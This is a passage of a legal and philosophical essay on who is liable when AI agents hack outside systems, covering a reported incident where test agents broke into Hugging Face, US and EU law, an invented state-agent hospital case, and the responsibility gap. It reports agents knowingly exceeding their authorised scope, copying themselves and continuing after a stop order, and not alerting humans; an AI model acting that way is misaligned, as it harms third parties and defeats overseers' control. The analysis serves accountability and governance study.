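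A prosecutor might try to supply the missing intent through the doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still guilty of murder. This would probably fail, because the doctrine needs a criminal intention to transfer, and hacking your own test target is lawful. A more promising argument is wilful blindness. If employees believed that agents were very likely breaking into outside systems and deliberately avoided finding out, a court could treat them as having known. The complaint's phrase "ignored or missed" covers both deliberate avoidance and a simple failure to notice, a difference that could decide a criminal case.

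Other lawyers think recklessness may be enough. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites a section of the CFAA that punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". It argues that a company takes a reckless risk if it disables a capable model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software and leaves it a route to the internet. That is a fair description of recklessness, but the section requires recklessness only about the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

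Cohen and colleagues also rely on two precedents showing that a defendant can be liable for what a program does after its release. Both have the same weakness, because in each a human wanted the program to get in. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread through university and military computers and disabled many of them. He had not meant to do any damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter computers without permission, the only intent the law required. In 2021 a judge let car owners sue Porsche over a remote software update that the company had sent on purpose and that allegedly caused damage.

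*Morris* is a much better precedent against the operator of exploit_agent, who set up a system to break into whatever it could. That operator may never have heard of a particular victim, just as Morris had not.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision about safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved the test, because they can use a documented analysis to answer a charge of recklessness. The advice is sound, but recklessness means ignoring a known risk, so the same document could also prove that the company knew about the risk.

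British law has a similar gap. The basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access, and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) finds no sign of that intent in this case. Another offence in the Act covers reckless damage to a computer's operation, but only by someone who knows that their conduct is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do this kind of harm. Such an offence would fit the July attack better than one that requires intent to hack, because the people involved were running a test.

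### What the prosecutors have said

American officials have shown little interest in prosecuting developers for accidents. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel told a Senate hearing that the bureau should pursue people who create models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". US attorney general Todd Blanche was less specific, saying that "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that".

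Patel was describing how the FBI should use its resources, and the CFAA itself has no such limit. A rule based only on why somebody created a model would also miss most of the attackers in these cases. The operators of the 2025 campaign clearly had criminal intent, even though Anthropic did not build Claude for espionage. In June President Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order targets users, and it does not resolve the problem of intent because it depends on the access already being illegal.

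ABC News adds that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. The comparison works well for civil liability, where carelessness is enough, but is much less help to a prosecutor who has to prove that the developer intended the harm.

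### Suing for negligence

A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a loss of a kind the law recognises, but doesn't have to prove that anyone meant harm.

Duty is the simplest element of negligence when the harm is physical, because California law expects everyone to use ordinary care to avoid injuring others or damaging their property. To decide whether a defendant breached that duty, American courts sometimes use a formula Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under this formula, a defendant is negligent for failing to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In a hypothetical case, watching the agents continuously would have cost $200,000, and without it there was a 5 percent chance of a break-in that would cost $10 million. The expected loss was $500,000, so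 skipping the precaution was negligent.

It is hard to estimate the probability without using hindsight. OpenAI's agents had already tried a Hugging Face credential and reached the internet in May, which makes a later break-in look foreseeable. The law requires only that this general kind of harm was foreseeable, so nobody had to predict that the victim would be Hugging Face. OpenAI can reply that the signs came from different projects and that nobody had connected them. This excuse is weaker if nobody connected them because it was nobody's job. Mishcon de Reya notes that the next company will find it harder to claim it could not have foreseen such an attack.

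Causation also looks strong, because OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm before the break-in. California's evidence rules generally prevent a plaintiff from using later improvements to prove negligence, but they allow such evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible.

The biggest obstacle to a negligence claim may be the kind of loss Hugging Face suffered. It spent time and money investigating the intrusion and replacing credentials, but it has not reported that anyone was hurt. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a gas leak could not recover lost earnings through negligence, because the leak had neither injured them nor damaged their property. A court that saw Hugging Face's costs as purely financial might reach the same result. Hugging Face could argue that tampering with its servers damaged its property.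 It could also sue under the CFAA, which covers the cost of responding to an intrusion, but it would have to prove intentional access. The CFAA also rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software.

A more drastic alternative to negligence is strict liability, which courts impose for some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. The defendant pays however careful it was. Nelson's tiger would also fall under strict liability, since the owner of a wild animal traditionally pays for the harm it does even if the cage was locked. Running hundreds of agents trained to hack, with their safeguards reduced, somewhat resembles blasting. Strict liability would spare victims a long argument about what OpenAI should have known, but a developer that had isolated its test perfectly and suffered a freak accident would pay as much as one that had been careless.

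### California's AB 316

In California, a developer can't defend against a claim for harm by blaming the agents themselves. Since January 2026, a state law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 removes only that argument. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can still argue that someone else was at fault, including the victim. The law also creates no new basis for liability, because the plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other claim. OpenAI could therefore argue that no reasonable company would have expected this attack, but it could not argue that it owes nothing because the agents acted on their own.

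In practice the two arguments can be hard to separate. An agent's autonomy is often why its behaviour was difficult to predict, so a defendant may use much the same facts to argue that the harm was not foreseeable. The law mainly stops a case from ending early on the ground that no human gave the order. It has less effect on a jury's decision about what the developer should have expected.

AB 316 applies less clearly to Bonta's lawsuit. It covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", which here is the people of California, but the most obvious victim is Hugging Face. This may matter little, because OpenAI has so far discussed industry-wide risks in its public reply and has not blamed the agents.

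### Defective products and the new European rules

Strict product liability also does not require proof of carelessness. In California, a manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect in its product injures anyone, including a bystander, or damages their property other than the product itself. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. Florida claimed both strict liability and negligence in the lawsuit it filed in June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That case concerns what ChatGPT tells its users. Bonta included neither claim in his case, which concerns break-ins.

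The July attack would be a poor test of product liability, because the doctrine covers goods that a company puts on the market and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The doctrine would better fit a case in which a company sells an agent for office work and the agent wipes a customer's machines.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI systems. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its cybersecurity and any ability to learn after release. The injured person doesn't have to prove negligence.

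The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume this when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. For an attack by a hosted agent, these rules would shift much of the burden to the developer, which has the records.

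But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company. Neither could a person whose private messages an agent had only copied, because the directive does not cover invasions of privacy. Many of the agents in these cases stole data without destroying any, and their victims would have to rely on data protection law or on ordinary negligence rules, which differ between member states.

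| Legal route | Who can use it | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law, in a case like Bonta's | The state | Penalties and profits, with no need to prove a victim's loss |
| Public nuisance, in a case like Bonta's | The state | An order to remove the danger, or the cost of doing so |
| Civil claim under the CFAA | Anyone with a qualifying loss, usually at least $5,000 | Costs of investigation and repair, and income lost while a service is down |
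| Negligence in California | Anyone to whom the defendant owed a duty | Injury and property damage, but purely financial losses only in special cases |
| Product liability in California | Anyone injured, or whose other property is damaged | Injury and damage to other property |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Individuals | Death, injury, private property, and private data that is destroyed or corrupted |

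Most of these rules protect much better against physical injury and property damage than against purely financial loss. A case in which patients die after an agent shuts down a hospital's systems would therefore raise very different issues from one in which a company has to spend a month changing passwords.

### When developer and tester are different companies

OpenAI both trained the models and ran the test. But developers often hire outside evaluators, such as the security company Irregular, to find out what their models can do, and one company may supply the model while another builds the environment meant to contain it.

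Such environments have failed at Anthropic and Meta. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own testing records and found that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations, according to Cohen and colleagues. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no access to it. ABC News reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration after one of its models reached the internet during a test and hacked another company.

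The false instruction in Anthropic's case matters for deciding fault. A model told that it is in a sealed environment may treat a real company's server as part of the exercise. The error is then at least partly in the description of the test, and whoever wrote it without checking the network would bear some of the blame, even if someone else had connected the test environment to the network.

Suppose an evaluator builds a test environment, accidentally leaves it connected to the internet, and runs a developer's model in it. The evaluator controlled the network and could have checked it most easily. The developer knew the model best, chose to supply it with reduced safeguards, and could have required proof that the environment was sealed. If the model ran on the developer's servers, the developer could also have noticed from the prompts and replies that the agent was attacking a third party.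 A jury could reasonably find both the evaluator and the developer negligent.

If a victim loses $1 million in repair costs and the jury puts 70 percent of the fault on the evaluator and 30 percent on the developer, California law lets the victim collect the whole $1 million in economic losses from either company. The company that pays can recover the other's share, but if the evaluator cannot pay its $700,000, the developer bears that cost too. A contract between the two companies can change who ends up paying, but it cannot take away the victim's right to sue either one. The risk of having to cover an evaluator's share gives developers a reason to choose evaluators carefully and check their work.

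The rule only works if the victim knows about the attack. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case had not noticed anything until Anthropic found it. Heavy liability could therefore discourage developers from examining old test records, since what they find may lead to a lawsuit. Bonta has used OpenAI's admission about the 80 losses of control against it. The best answer is probably to punish concealment more severely than the accident, so that developers are better off if they look and report. California's incident-reporting law could do this if it covered ordinary break-ins.

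### The host and the publisher of open weights

The developer is in a stronger position when a customer misuses a model it hosts. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the operators chose the targets and approved the attacks, so they are the obvious defendants. In negligence, someone else's deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation, unless the defendant should have guarded against it. A developer that monitors its customers, as Anthropic does, can hardly argue that misuse is unforeseeable, but it can cite the monitoring as evidence that it took reasonable care.

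A model provider's liability depends most on what it knew about the particular customer. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled that Twitter and other platforms had not aided a terrorist attack merely by providing the same services to the Islamic State group as to everyone else. A model provider that serves an unknown hacker among millions of customers could make a similar argument. The argument would be much weaker if a victim had reported the account and the provider had left it open for another month.

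Congress might change these rules. ABC News compares the issue to Section 230, the 1996 law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has told lawmakers that AI laboratories are asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposes it.

Unlike a host, a publisher of open weights cannot cut off an attacker such as BOSSAI's operator. This lack of control is the main reason both to excuse publishers and to hold them liable.

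The argument for liability is that a developer can no longer prevent harm once it publishes a model's weights, so the law should hold it responsible for the decision to publish. Developers know that people strip safeguards from open models soon after release. They can test beforehand what an altered version could do and withhold the weights if the results are alarming, whereas the eventual victims have no say. Many developers also gain from the release, through publicity or by selling related services. If the operator is untraceable and the developer owes nothing, the victim bears the whole loss from a risk that somebody else chose to take.

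One argument against this is that the publisher did not choose the attacker, unlike someone who lends a car to a drunk driver. Another is that, between the release and the harm, at least one person decided to attack and often another altered the model. Patel said there should be no punishment when someone "created something lawfully and then a criminal took it and changed it". AB 316 would not prevent the publisher from making these arguments, because the publisher would be blaming a human criminal rather than the AI.

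Causation is also hard to prove. An attacker who could not have downloaded one model might have used another that was nearly as good, so the publisher may have made little difference to the victim. Open models are also useful for defence. Mishcon de Reya reports that Hugging Face used one after its break-in because the safeguards on commercial hosted models, which could not distinguish defenders from attackers, had blocked its requests. A liability rule severe enough to end open releases would have removed that option, while publishers in countries that ignore foreign judgments could have continued releasing models.

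The objection about causation is strong for most releases but weak for a model that is clearly ahead of everything else people can download. Strict liability for every misuse would therefore go too far, while complete immunity would excuse a publisher that released the weights even after its own tests showed a dangerous new ability. Negligence is a workable middle course. A court would ask what the altered model added to the tools attackers already had, and whether the publisher had made a serious effort to find out. Even then, a victim who did not know which model the attacker used would have nobody to sue, and an expert witness for the defence might discredit a fingerprint that is right only four times out of five.

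Under European law, by contrast, liability can depend on whether the release was commercial. The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a small model as a hobby is exempt, but a company that releases weights to attract paying customers may not be. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially can become liable as its manufacturer. That rule could apply to a business that sells models with the refusals removed, but probably not to people who publish such models free of charge.

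## A state's agent exceeds its orders: an invented case under international law

California can sue OpenAI in its own courts. But if one government's AI agent damages a hospital in another country, that country must rely on the law of state responsibility, which no international court has yet applied to an AI agent. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* predicts that this law will stay formally stable while its application to cyber operations becomes less certain. An invented case shows where the law is uncertain.

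State A wants to know State B's position in trade talks. It sends an agent to copy files from B's trade ministry, with instructions to damage nothing. The ministry rents servers from a company that also serves a hospital in State C, though nobody in State A has heard of the hospital. While searching the company's systems for passwords, the agent finds that a monitoring program has detected it, and it shuts down the machines that run the program. The hospital's network depends on the same machines and is down for three days. During that time, the hospital turns away emergency patients and permanently loses some records.

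Suppose that investigators have already proved who ran the agent, so that only the legal questions remain.

### A military unit runs the agent

If A's military runs the agent, Article 4 applies because the armed forces are an organ of the state, and A would probably be responsible for the outage. Under Article 7, A could not avoid responsibility by pointing to its instruction to damage nothing, just as it could not if a soldier had disobeyed orders.

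Samuli Haataja, an Australian legal scholar, reaches this result in a chapter of the volume edited by Liivoja and Väljataga. In Haataja's analysis, attribution depends on whether the officers who used the software were acting in an official capacity, even if the software exceeded its orders. The officers in this case were acting in that capacity.

The exception is an officer who uses the agent for private ends. Haataja imagines an official who altered Stuxnet to also sabotage a competitor of the official's family business. The Mexican officers who killed Caire had uniforms and a barracks that marked them as acting for the state, but malware has no such signs. Haataja suggests that servers known to belong to a state agency could also mark an act as the state's. The state would then find it hard to pass off an attack from those servers as a private crime.

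C's case is weakest on a separate point. It still has to identify a rule of international law that the outage broke.

### Tool or proxy?

The argument so far treats the agent as a tool. If it were more like a proxy, C would have to prove that A controlled it.

Haataja defends the tool view by defining autonomy as the ability to pursue an operator's goals without continual instructions. On this definition, people control an autonomous system in advance. Stuxnet operated in an Iranian facility whose computers were not connected to the internet, so its makers had to write everything it might need into its code. Mayhem, a program that won a hacking contest between machines in 2016, had more freedom. It chose which opponents to attack and which of its own flaws to repair, and its repair decisions "often surprised" its developers. But they had set its purpose and supplied its techniques, so Haataja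 regards it as a tool too. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) likewise argues that military AI raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility.

Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* makes the best case for doubting this. The articles on state responsibility assume that human beings act for the state, and Boutin infers that a human act or omission must have helped to cause the breach. With present systems, such an act or omission is usually easy to find. A commander decided to switch on the air-defence system, even though it may fire by itself too quickly for its operator to have a real chance to intervene. Officials decided to adopt the system that recommends targets, even though it may work too fast for its operator to check them.

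A future system might develop in ways that no human could control, and its link to any human decision could then be too weak to attribute its conduct to the state. Boutin proposes treating the system itself as acting under the state's instructions, direction or control, which would bring it under Article 8, the rule for proxies. Boutin is uneasy about this because it implies that software could have moral agency or legal personality. Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) misreads Boutin as absolving the state in this situation, when the point of using Article 8 is to keep the state responsible.

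But Article 8 may not achieve that. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) points out that Article 7 covers state organs and bodies with governmental authority, but not proxies. A state could therefore argue that its agent had clearly gone beyond its instructions, a defence it would not have for a soldier.

Gaeta also rejects the premise that a human must have caused the breach. The International Law Commission deliberately based attribution on legal criteria, not on factual causation. People's conduct counts as the state's when they perform a state function. If an army attacks with an autonomous weapon, the attack is the state's, even if the weapon strikes a target nobody intended. Gaeta adds that Boutin accepts the decision to deploy as a sufficient link for today's autonomous systems but gives no good reason why it would not be enough for more advanced ones.

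For agents run by a state's own forces, Gaeta has the better argument. The proxy view would also create a bad incentive, because the less a state could control what it released, the stronger its defence would be. Causation may still matter later, because some rules are broken only if the conduct caused a particular harm. Causation is easy to show in the hospital case, since the agent shut down the machines.

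### Does setting a goal amount to control?

A government might give its agents legal personality and then blame them for an attack. Haataja concludes that this would fail because software cannot act contrary to its programming, so nothing it does falls outside its instructions. The state exercised control when it set the agent's goals and limits, even if nobody supervised the agent afterwards.

This reasoning suits Stuxnet better than an agent built on a language model, because the agent's "programming" could mean two things. If it means everything that determines the model's behaviour, including the numbers that training produced, no act could fall outside it, and every agent would be under control by definition. If it means the task the operator set, an agent can depart from it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. A state that writes a page of instructions for a commercial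 model has also shaped much less of the model's behaviour than Stuxnet's developers shaped of the worm's.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* describes effective control as including the ability to start parts of an operation and to order a halt. Writing the agent's goal gives A the first ability, but not the second if the agent is running somewhere A cannot reach.

A can cite the *Nicaragua* judgment in its favour, because even planning the contras' operations was not enough to give the US effective control. But the cases differ, because the contras had aims of their own, while nothing would have led A's agent into the company's systems if A had not sent it after the ministry's files.

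Setting the goal is therefore good evidence of control over steps that serve it, such as disabling the monitoring program. If the agent had gone on to mine cryptocurrency on the hospital's computers, setting the goal would be poor evidence of control over the mining. On the tool view, if a military unit started the agent, its state would be responsible for both acts. Who started the agent matters more than how closely anyone controlled it, at least when the operator is an organ of the state.

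### A contractor runs it on instructions

Governments may prefer to hire a company. Just Security describes a US memo that invites private industry to take part in offensive cyber operations but prohibits operations likely to kill or seriously injure people.

If a contractor runs the agent on A's instructions, Article 8 applies, or Article 5 if A's law gives the company governmental authority. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* has two similar examples, both discussed by Haataja. In one, a state authorises a company to attack another state's industrial control systems, and the malware spreads and causes damage in a third state. The manual attributes that damage to the state that hired the company. In the other, a company is told to produce malware for use against one state but uses it against another. The manual does not attribute that attack to the state that gave the instructions, because the attack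 was outside them.

State A's responsibility depends on whether the harmful act was incidental to the mission or clearly beyond it. State A would probably be responsible for the harm to the hospital, because the agent shut down the machines to continue its search. State A would not be responsible for a ransom demand if the contractor, for its own profit, had also instructed the agent to hold the hospital's records to ransom.

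The scope of the instructions is the most doubtful part of C's claim. The International Court of Justice requires instructions for each operation in which a violation occurs, and lawyers disagree about how specific they must be. James Crawford, who guided the articles on state responsibility to completion, thought that an open-ended order could make the state responsible for anything conceivably within it. On his view, an order to "get the files by any available route" would cover much more than an order listing permitted servers.

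A state could exploit this by writing narrow instructions for an agent that it knows will ignore them. Haataja cites the view that tribunals should consider whether the state had accepted that the unlawful act was likely. Under that approach, C could argue that the narrow instructions were a pretence if A's own tests had shown the agent entering other networks, though C would first have to obtain the test results.

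### A criminal group runs an agent the state supplied

Suppose instead that A gives the agent to a criminal group, which decides to rob the ministry. Article 8 still applies, but A would probably be responsible only for supplying the agent, as the US was for arming the contras, and not for the harm to the hospital.

But unlike a rifle, an agent can be supplied with instructions for a specific operation. A might have instructed it to copy the trade ministry's files and send them to A's server, leaving the group to do little more than start it. That would resemble an order to carry out a particular operation and make the case for attribution much stronger. C would have to prove what instructions the agent contained when A handed it over. The group could have rewritten them since then, and a copy recovered from the group's computers would not necessarily show who wrote them.

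### The agent copies itself and continues

The military unit learns of the outage and orders the agent to stop, but the agent has already copied itself to machines in other countries. The copies keep looking for the trade files, and a week later they disable another hospital.

On the tool view, Articles 4 and 7 still make A responsible. Neither its order to damage nothing nor its order to stop is a defence. A state must also end a wrongful act that is still going on, so sending a command that does not stop the copies would not be enough. A might have to tell other governments where the copies are likely to be and how to disable them.

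On the proxy view, A could argue that it lost effective control once it could no longer order the agent to stop. If that argument succeeded, no state would be responsible for the hospital damaged later, even though A had built and released the agent.

The least clear question is how long the copies' acts remain attributable to A. If a criminal finds a copy a year later and gives it a new task, the resulting attack is the criminal's, because a new human decision has intervened. But if a copy is still pursuing A's original task, there is no new operator to blame, and nothing in the articles ends A's responsibility merely because time has passed.

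Lost copies of an agent are a bigger problem than lost weapons. Dubber and Lazar (2025) observe in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that a physical weapon that escapes control eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, whereas software can replicate. Just Security adds that agents built to defeat an enemy's defences are also the most likely to be able to resist shutdown.

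In another chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland discuss what software attacks leave behind. Stuxnet's code remained on thousands of computers that it was not meant to harm. States have no general duty to remove the remnants of an attack, although many have accepted a duty to clear explosives left after a war. Tattersall and Copeland suggest that a cyber weapon may need to stop spreading or erase itself from machines that were not its target. This would limit the damage an escaped agent could do but also destroy evidence of who had sent it.

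### A private laboratory's test agent escapes

In the last variation, a private laboratory in A is testing an agent that escapes and enters a database belonging to B's government. California alleges that this happened in 2026.

A private company's accident is not an act of the state where the company is based, unless an exception in Article 5, 8 or 11 applies. If a government institute had run the same test, the accident would be an act of the state under Article 4, even though nobody meant to attack anyone.

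B's best remaining claim is that A breached its duty of due diligence. A Verfassungsblog article argues that states have a duty to prevent harm by rogue AI systems, based on their existing duties to protect human rights and to keep activities on their territory from harming other countries. The article acknowledges that A could plead that it made its best efforts or that nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour. The rule on cross-border harm also mainly concerns physical consequences, and copying a database has none. At a minimum, A would have to show that it had regulations in place.

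B would struggle most to show that A knew, or should have known, about the danger. OpenAI did not realise for eleven days that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the US government could hardly have known sooner. Laws that require laboratories to report incidents could make such knowledge easier to prove, because a government that had already received several reports of escaped agents from one laboratory could not easily claim to be surprised by the next escape.

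### Which rules require intent

Attribution establishes only that the act was A's. C must also show a breach. The articles on state responsibility have no general requirement of intent or carelessness, so each rule sets its own conditions. The table shows these conditions for the version in which A's military runs the agent.

| Rule | Does intent matter? | Likely result for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
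| Respect for another state's sovereignty | No | Probably breached, though Britain doubts that sovereignty is a separate rule |
| Ban on intervening in another state's affairs | Probably, because the rule concerns coercion | Probably not breached, since A was not trying to make C do anything |
| Ban on the use of force | Usually not, since many states look mainly at the effects | Doubtful unless people died or the damage was severe |
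| Genocide Convention | Yes, the state must intend to destroy a group | Not breached |

C should therefore rely on sovereignty. B, the intended target of the spying, may have a weaker claim than C, which was harmed by accident, because peacetime espionage does not in itself violate international law.

### Whether a mistake excuses

A would probably say that the outage was a mistake. The articles contain no general defence of mistake, so A might plead force majeure under Article 23. This covers an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to comply with the law. A state cannot rely on it if it caused the situation or accepted the risk. A chose to send an agent into shared systems, so the defence would probably fail. Gaeta similarly doubts that force majeure could often excuse a state whose autonomous weapon hits the wrong target.

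Some lawyers argue that the wartime rules on targeting implicitly permit an honest and reasonable mistake. Gaeta disagrees about many of those rules, including the ban on attacking civilians. If a reasonable mistake did excuse the attacker, the opacity of AI systems would make a mistake easier to claim and harder to disprove.

Marques proposes judging states by what they could reasonably have foreseen. Stuxnet spread beyond its target, so a state that releases similar software should expect the same. Manipulation of an AI system might excuse a state only if it was highly sophisticated or unprecedented, so known methods such as corrupting training data would not qualify. This standard suits rules that depend on foreseeability, but it would make a sovereignty claim harder for C. C would have to argue about how well A had tested its agent, and only A holds the records.

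Governments sometimes pay for a mistake without admitting that it was unlawful. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States agreed in 1996 to compensate the victims' families but did not accept legal responsibility.

### Making states pay without fault

Boutin suggests that governments discuss strict liability for military AI, under which a state would pay for the harm its systems caused however careful it had been. A 1972 treaty already imposes strict liability for damage that space objects cause on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars.

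Strict liability would spare C from proving that the outage broke any other rule. It might also make A more willing to pay, because payment would not be an admission of wrongdoing. But other countries can watch a rocket launch, whereas a spy agency has good reason to hide its AI agents. Strict liability would therefore work best for systems that governments use openly, such as automated network defences, and worst for the operation in this case.

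Boutin also wants states to be responsible earlier, when they develop or buy a system. They would have to test whether it could comply with their legal obligations, and not having asked the supplier how it worked would be no excuse. A might have prevented the outage by testing the agent on a copy of a shared network. But other governments would rarely see the test results, so they would struggle to enforce the duty before something went wrong.

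### Retaliating against an accident

At first, C sees only that its hospital's network is down and that the evidence points to A. Even if C correctly attributes the outage to A, it may wrongly conclude that A intended it.

Under international law, C may use countermeasures only to make A stop or repair the damage, not to punish A. If the agent has already stopped, C may use them only to press for compensation and other forms of repair. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the harm.

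The greater danger is that C treats the outage as an armed attack and uses force in self-defence. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* discusses nearly the same case, in which spying unexpectedly causes serious damage. Most of its experts thought that only the operation's scale and effects mattered, not the spying state's intentions. If many patients had died, C might have a right to use force even though the spying state wanted only trade files. C would still have to show that force was necessary, which would be difficult once the agent had stopped.

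It is fair to make A pay for harm it did not intend, because otherwise the hospital would bear the cost of A's spying. Killing people in A over a mistake that has ended is much harder to justify. If C is considering force, it should give great weight to A's intentions, since they are the best guide to whether another attack is coming.

A may be unable to convince C of those intentions. A's best evidence would be its instruction to damage nothing, but producing it would mean admitting to B that A had been spying. C might also suspect that A had written the instruction afterwards. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened by comparing their records, which hostile governments are much less likely to do.

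Automated defences could leave even less time for an explanation. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) warn that such systems may block or reroute traffic, or use deception, in ways that affect other countries, escalating a conflict without a human decision. If C's defences disabled the servers the attack came from, they could cut off B's trade ministry, which rents servers from the same company.

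Dubber and Lazar think that states have reasons to deploy autonomous agents before fully testing them. One is deterrence, since an agent could be set to retaliate automatically if an attack cut it off from its government. Such an agent might mistake an accidental outage for an attack, and nobody would be able to correct it. Just Security considers the worst case to be an operation that spreads to systems used to command nuclear weapons, or only appears to target them. It recommends that states promise not to use autonomous agents against those systems, and that senior US officials approve any high-risk operation in advance. Such a promise would not have protected the hospital, because A never intended to affect it.

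## Whether the model itself can be responsible

In the invented hospital case, a copy of State A's agent kept running after its operators ordered it to stop, and no new operator had taken it over. Some people would blame the software for what it did next. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warns that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Calling the model responsible for such actions could mean that it caused them, that it is to blame for them, or that the law should treat it as a person.

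### Cause, blame and legal status

Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents caused the July break-in. OpenAI first treated it mainly as a security problem, then attributed it in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* to "misaligned strategies", meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways OpenAI did not want. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions experts who thought OpenAI had set up its test environment badly, and argues that playing down the role of a misaligned AI misses the point. Both explanations can be true, because a misaligned model can start an attack that spreads through a flaw in the test environment.

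Causing harm doesn't make something blameworthy. A sleepwalker who starts a fire by knocking over a candle is not to blame for it. Being blameworthy is also different from being a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that Roman slaves were not legal persons, though they could knowingly do wrong. A company is a legal person, but many philosophers doubt that it can be guilty of anything independently of the people who work for it.

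### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could fairly answer. The argument has three premises:

1. People are responsible only for what they can foresee and control.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot fully foresee or control what it does.
3. The machine itself cannot be to blame.

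If all three are true, nobody is responsible for some of the harm. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered blaming the programmer, the commander and the machine, and rejected each option. He rejected blaming the machine because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. Dubber and Lazar summarise his conclusion as being that using such weapons is unethical, because somebody must be justly accountable for killing in war.

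The premise about foresight and control is too strict. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is still to blame for choosing to drink and drive. Similarly, a person can be to blame for choosing to run an unpredictable system if they know roughly what could go wrong and take too few precautions.

Developers can control much of what a model does, even though they cannot predict all of it. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often models tried to compromise outside infrastructure during the ExploitGym test. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the harness and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products, which it had chosen not to use when testing the agents.

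These replies leave a smaller gap. OpenAI's staff may be to blame for careless testing, but that is a lesser wrong than deliberately breaking into a company, which no human did. John Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in 2016, because people want to punish somebody and nobody deserves the punishment. Similar gaps already follow many industrial accidents. Victims still need compensation, which negligence law can often provide even when nobody intended the harm.

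When people want a culprit, they can also put too much blame on whoever was closest to the harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Mukherjee and Chang note that prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Prosecutors did charge the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The charge had some basis, because the driver had been watching a phone, but Uber had designed the system and the test.

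The remaining premise is that a machine cannot be to blame. Even if that is false, blaming the machine does not excuse the humans, because one party's blame does not reduce another's. For example, a guard who slept through a burglary is still at fault even though the burglar is guilty.

### What the agents knew

Philosophers usually hold a person blameworthy for an act only if they knew what they were doing, knew it was wrong, and had control over it. The Hugging Face agents left unusually good evidence on both their knowledge and their control.

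Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that it was exceeding its scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If a person had written that, it would be strong evidence that they knew they were exceeding their scope.

None of the agents tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents had the authority to settle the matter.

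This evidence is limited because the reviewers checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended, and they used AI models to do it. OpenAI also allowed the reviewers to publish only 30 passages of reasoning word for word, so many of their examples are paraphrases.

A deeper problem is that a model's written reasoning may leave out what caused its action, or give a reason that made no difference. People also invent reasons for what they do, so this alone does not set models apart. The written reasoning does show that the relevant information was present when the agent acted, which rules out the excuse that nothing in the agent's processing registered the boundary. It can also help predict what the agent will do next.

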